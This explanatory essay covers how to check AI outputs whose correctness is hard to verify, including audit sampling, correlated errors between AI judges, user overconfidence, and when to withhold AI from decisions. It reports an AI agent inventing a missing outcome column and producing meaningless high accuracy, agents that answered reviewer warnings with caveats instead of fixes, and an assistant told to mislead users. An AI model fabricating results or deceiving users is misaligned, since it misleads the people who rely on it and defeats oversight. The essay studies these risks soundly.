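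The organisation can only learn what share of errors its auditors catch by planting errors, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. Any kind of mistake that auditors never notice will survive, however many outputs they examine. The calculation also fails if someone chooses the sample by hand or audits only the cases customers complain about.

Audits for rare disasters need very large samples. To show that fewer than one output in 10,000 contains an error, perfect auditors would have to examine about 30,000 outputs without finding any. Open-ended work takes a long time to audit even at a modest standard, such as fewer than one output in 100 with an error, which requires about 300 error-free outputs. Kirgis and colleagues report that experts took days to grade each AI-written research paper. At two days each, 300 papers would take 600 working days.

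An audit prevents harm only if people act on what they find. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. They often recognised an error without revising anything.

### Second opinions and checks of the reasoning

If a second judge independently reaches the same answer, the answer is more likely to be right. But agreement is much weaker evidence when both judges make the same mistakes. The table shows two judges who each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

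| How the judges' errors are related | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 82% | 99% |
| Half have a shared cause | 91% | 94% |
| All have a shared cause | 100% | 90% |

When one AI is used to check another, the pair that agrees most often provides the least reassurance. If an organisation chooses the second AI because it usually confirms the first, it may be choosing one with the same blind spots.

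Language models may share a preference for machine-written text. *AI Research Briefs*, a newsletter, summarises a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose product descriptions written by language models over human ones in 87% to 88% of cases, and machine-written abstracts of scientific papers over human ones in 77%. A shared preference would explain these choices, but the machine-written text might also have been better.

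A second AI can still be useful as a reviewer. The agents in the research experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviews identified many of the faults that human graders later found. None of these reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so they made little use of a correct warning.

Human second opinions are less likely to share an AI's mistakes, but they can be very inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report an estimate that repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

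A disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one or why. Checking the reasoning can reveal the mistake. A reader can look up the sources, repeat the arithmetic and check whether the conclusion follows. In a proof written in Lean, software checks every step. Outside mathematics, a logically valid argument can start from a false premise, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A persuasive explanation can also make errors harder to catch, as it did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

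### Judging work beyond one's own expertise

All of these checks require someone who can recognise an error. People often use AI for work they couldn't do themselves, which makes errors harder to recognise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the person's occupation.

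Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a technology company, including designers, software engineers and data scientists, 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the participants were told this in their instructions. Left to itself, the agent invented the missing record from other columns and then predicted it from the same columns, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. It was as if someone had marked everyone who worked long hours as having left, then found that long hours predict departures.

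Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 handed in one with this flaw. Two of the experts realised that their model was circular, but none of the data science novices did. Five of the twelve novices and three of the eight experts couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left. People who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but did no better.

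The study is small, and its time limit made careful checking difficult. Some experts did no better than novices because they delegated nearly everything. One expert handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. So expertise seems to help only when people have time to use it.

The accuracy score is the most worrying part of the example because it looked like a test against known answers, but the AI had made up those answers. Ma and colleagues used another language model to help grade the work, and it sometimes missed this flaw. The human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, most of them on this point.

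A conversation with an AI can also leave people feeling better informed than they are. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed a question after giving an answer they were unsure of. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer went from 51% to 47%.

### Does reliability carry over?

Good results on cases that people can check are often the only evidence that an AI will do well on cases they can't. This evidence can be strong when a case's difficulty doesn't affect whether people can check it. For example, if two scans look alike and only one patient happened to have a biopsy, an AI should read both equally well.

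Often, though, the checkable cases are easier. Suppose an AI reads 98% of clear scans correctly and 75% of unclear ones. If 90% of the scans in the archive are clear, its accuracy there will be 95.7%. If only half of the hospital's new scans are clear, its accuracy on those will be 86.5%. The hospital can correct for the different mix by counting clear and unclear scans. It still has to assume that the AI does as well on unclear scans without a biopsy as on those with one, and nobody can test that assumption without the missing biopsy results.

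AI's weaker performance on open-ended tasks than on defined ones is a reason to expect worse problems when the kind of work changes. Writing correct code for an experiment is little evidence that an AI can choose a worthwhile experiment. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could write the code but couldn't choose worthwhile experiments.

People seem to trust an assistant too readily after it has been right a few times. After answering four questions in a row correctly, an assistant persuaded 96% of participants to adopt a false answer to the fifth, although there were only 24 of them. Four correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because an assistant that is right just 47% of the time would get four in a row about once in 20 attempts.

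Researchers could test how far AI's reliability on checkable tasks extends to tasks that nobody has time to check by comparing its error rates on tasks that take an expert a minute, an hour and a week to check. If the rates are the same, it is reasonable to expect a similar rate on the unchecked tasks. If the rate rises steadily with checking time, the AI's record on quickly checked tasks will underestimate its error rate on the unchecked ones. Grading AI against unpublished research is one way to include tasks that take a long time to check.

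For parole, differences in strictness between boards could provide some of the missing outcomes. If cases are assigned to boards at random, lenient boards will release some prisoners whom stricter boards would have kept in prison, and an AI's predictions for them can be scored against what they did after release. No such comparison is possible for a moral question without an agreed answer. An AI can still get the facts wrong or apply its principles inconsistently, but doing well on factual questions doesn't show that its moral advice is sound.

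### The case for withholding AI

The strongest reason to keep AI out of uncheckable decisions is that its mistakes can be both hidden and identical. Suppose a thousand people ask a thousand different advisers the same question, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 people will get bad advice. If they all ask one model with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 50, but either everybody gets bad advice or nobody does. Such a widespread failure soon becomes obvious if people can see the outcomes, but it can continue for years if they can't.

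AI advice may also be harder to resist than human advice. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, even though participants received feedback. Persuasiveness also spreads good advice more widely, so it counts against AI only if the advice is unreliable, which nobody can establish when the results can't be checked.

Users may also struggle to tell deliberate deception from honest error. Participants who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant knew it was often wrong, but they rated the two explanations as almost equally likely (5.9 for deception and 5.7 for error on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them. If a developer or a flaw in training gave a model aims that conflict with its users' interests, users might attribute the results to ordinary mistakes.

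Audits and second opinions depend on people who can do the work themselves. If AI takes over a profession's routine cases, eventually fewer people will have the experience needed to judge its difficult ones.

### The case for using it anyway

If AI isn't used, people make the decision, and nobody can check their results either. A parole board never learns which prisoners it was wrong to keep in jail, whether or not it uses an algorithm. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted only when people have had feedback on their judgments, so long experience without feedback is weak evidence of skill. AI should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, including their inconsistencies.

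This argument does not show that the AI is better, since a model trained on thousands of unchecked human decisions may repeat their errors. But an AI is much easier to test than a human judge. Researchers can give it the same case twice, or change only the defendant's name and see whether the recommendation changes. They can also plant thousands of known cases among the real ones, whereas a human judge would hear few of these cases and would soon notice the repetition. These tests can expose inconsistency and some kinds of bias, but a system that passes them all may still be consistently wrong.

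Withholding AI also harms people, and nobody counts that harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between AI advice of unknown quality and no advice.

The case for withholding AI is strongest where one system would make many irreversible decisions, and weakest where people can reverse the decision and the human alternative is poor or missing. Between these extremes, an organisation can use AI while collecting evidence about its performance. The AI and a human can each judge every case before seeing the other's answer. Experts then review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

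The random sample is essential because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every case where both judges give the same wrong answer. The earlier pair of judges, who are each right 90% of the time and share the cause of half their errors, would disagree on about 95 of 1,000 cases and agree on the wrong answer in about 53. A random sample of 300 agreements would contain about 17 of those 53 errors, and experts as good as those in *EduPanel* would catch seven or eight. They would also flag about 28 correct answers as wrong, so a second reviewer would have to check the flagged cases.
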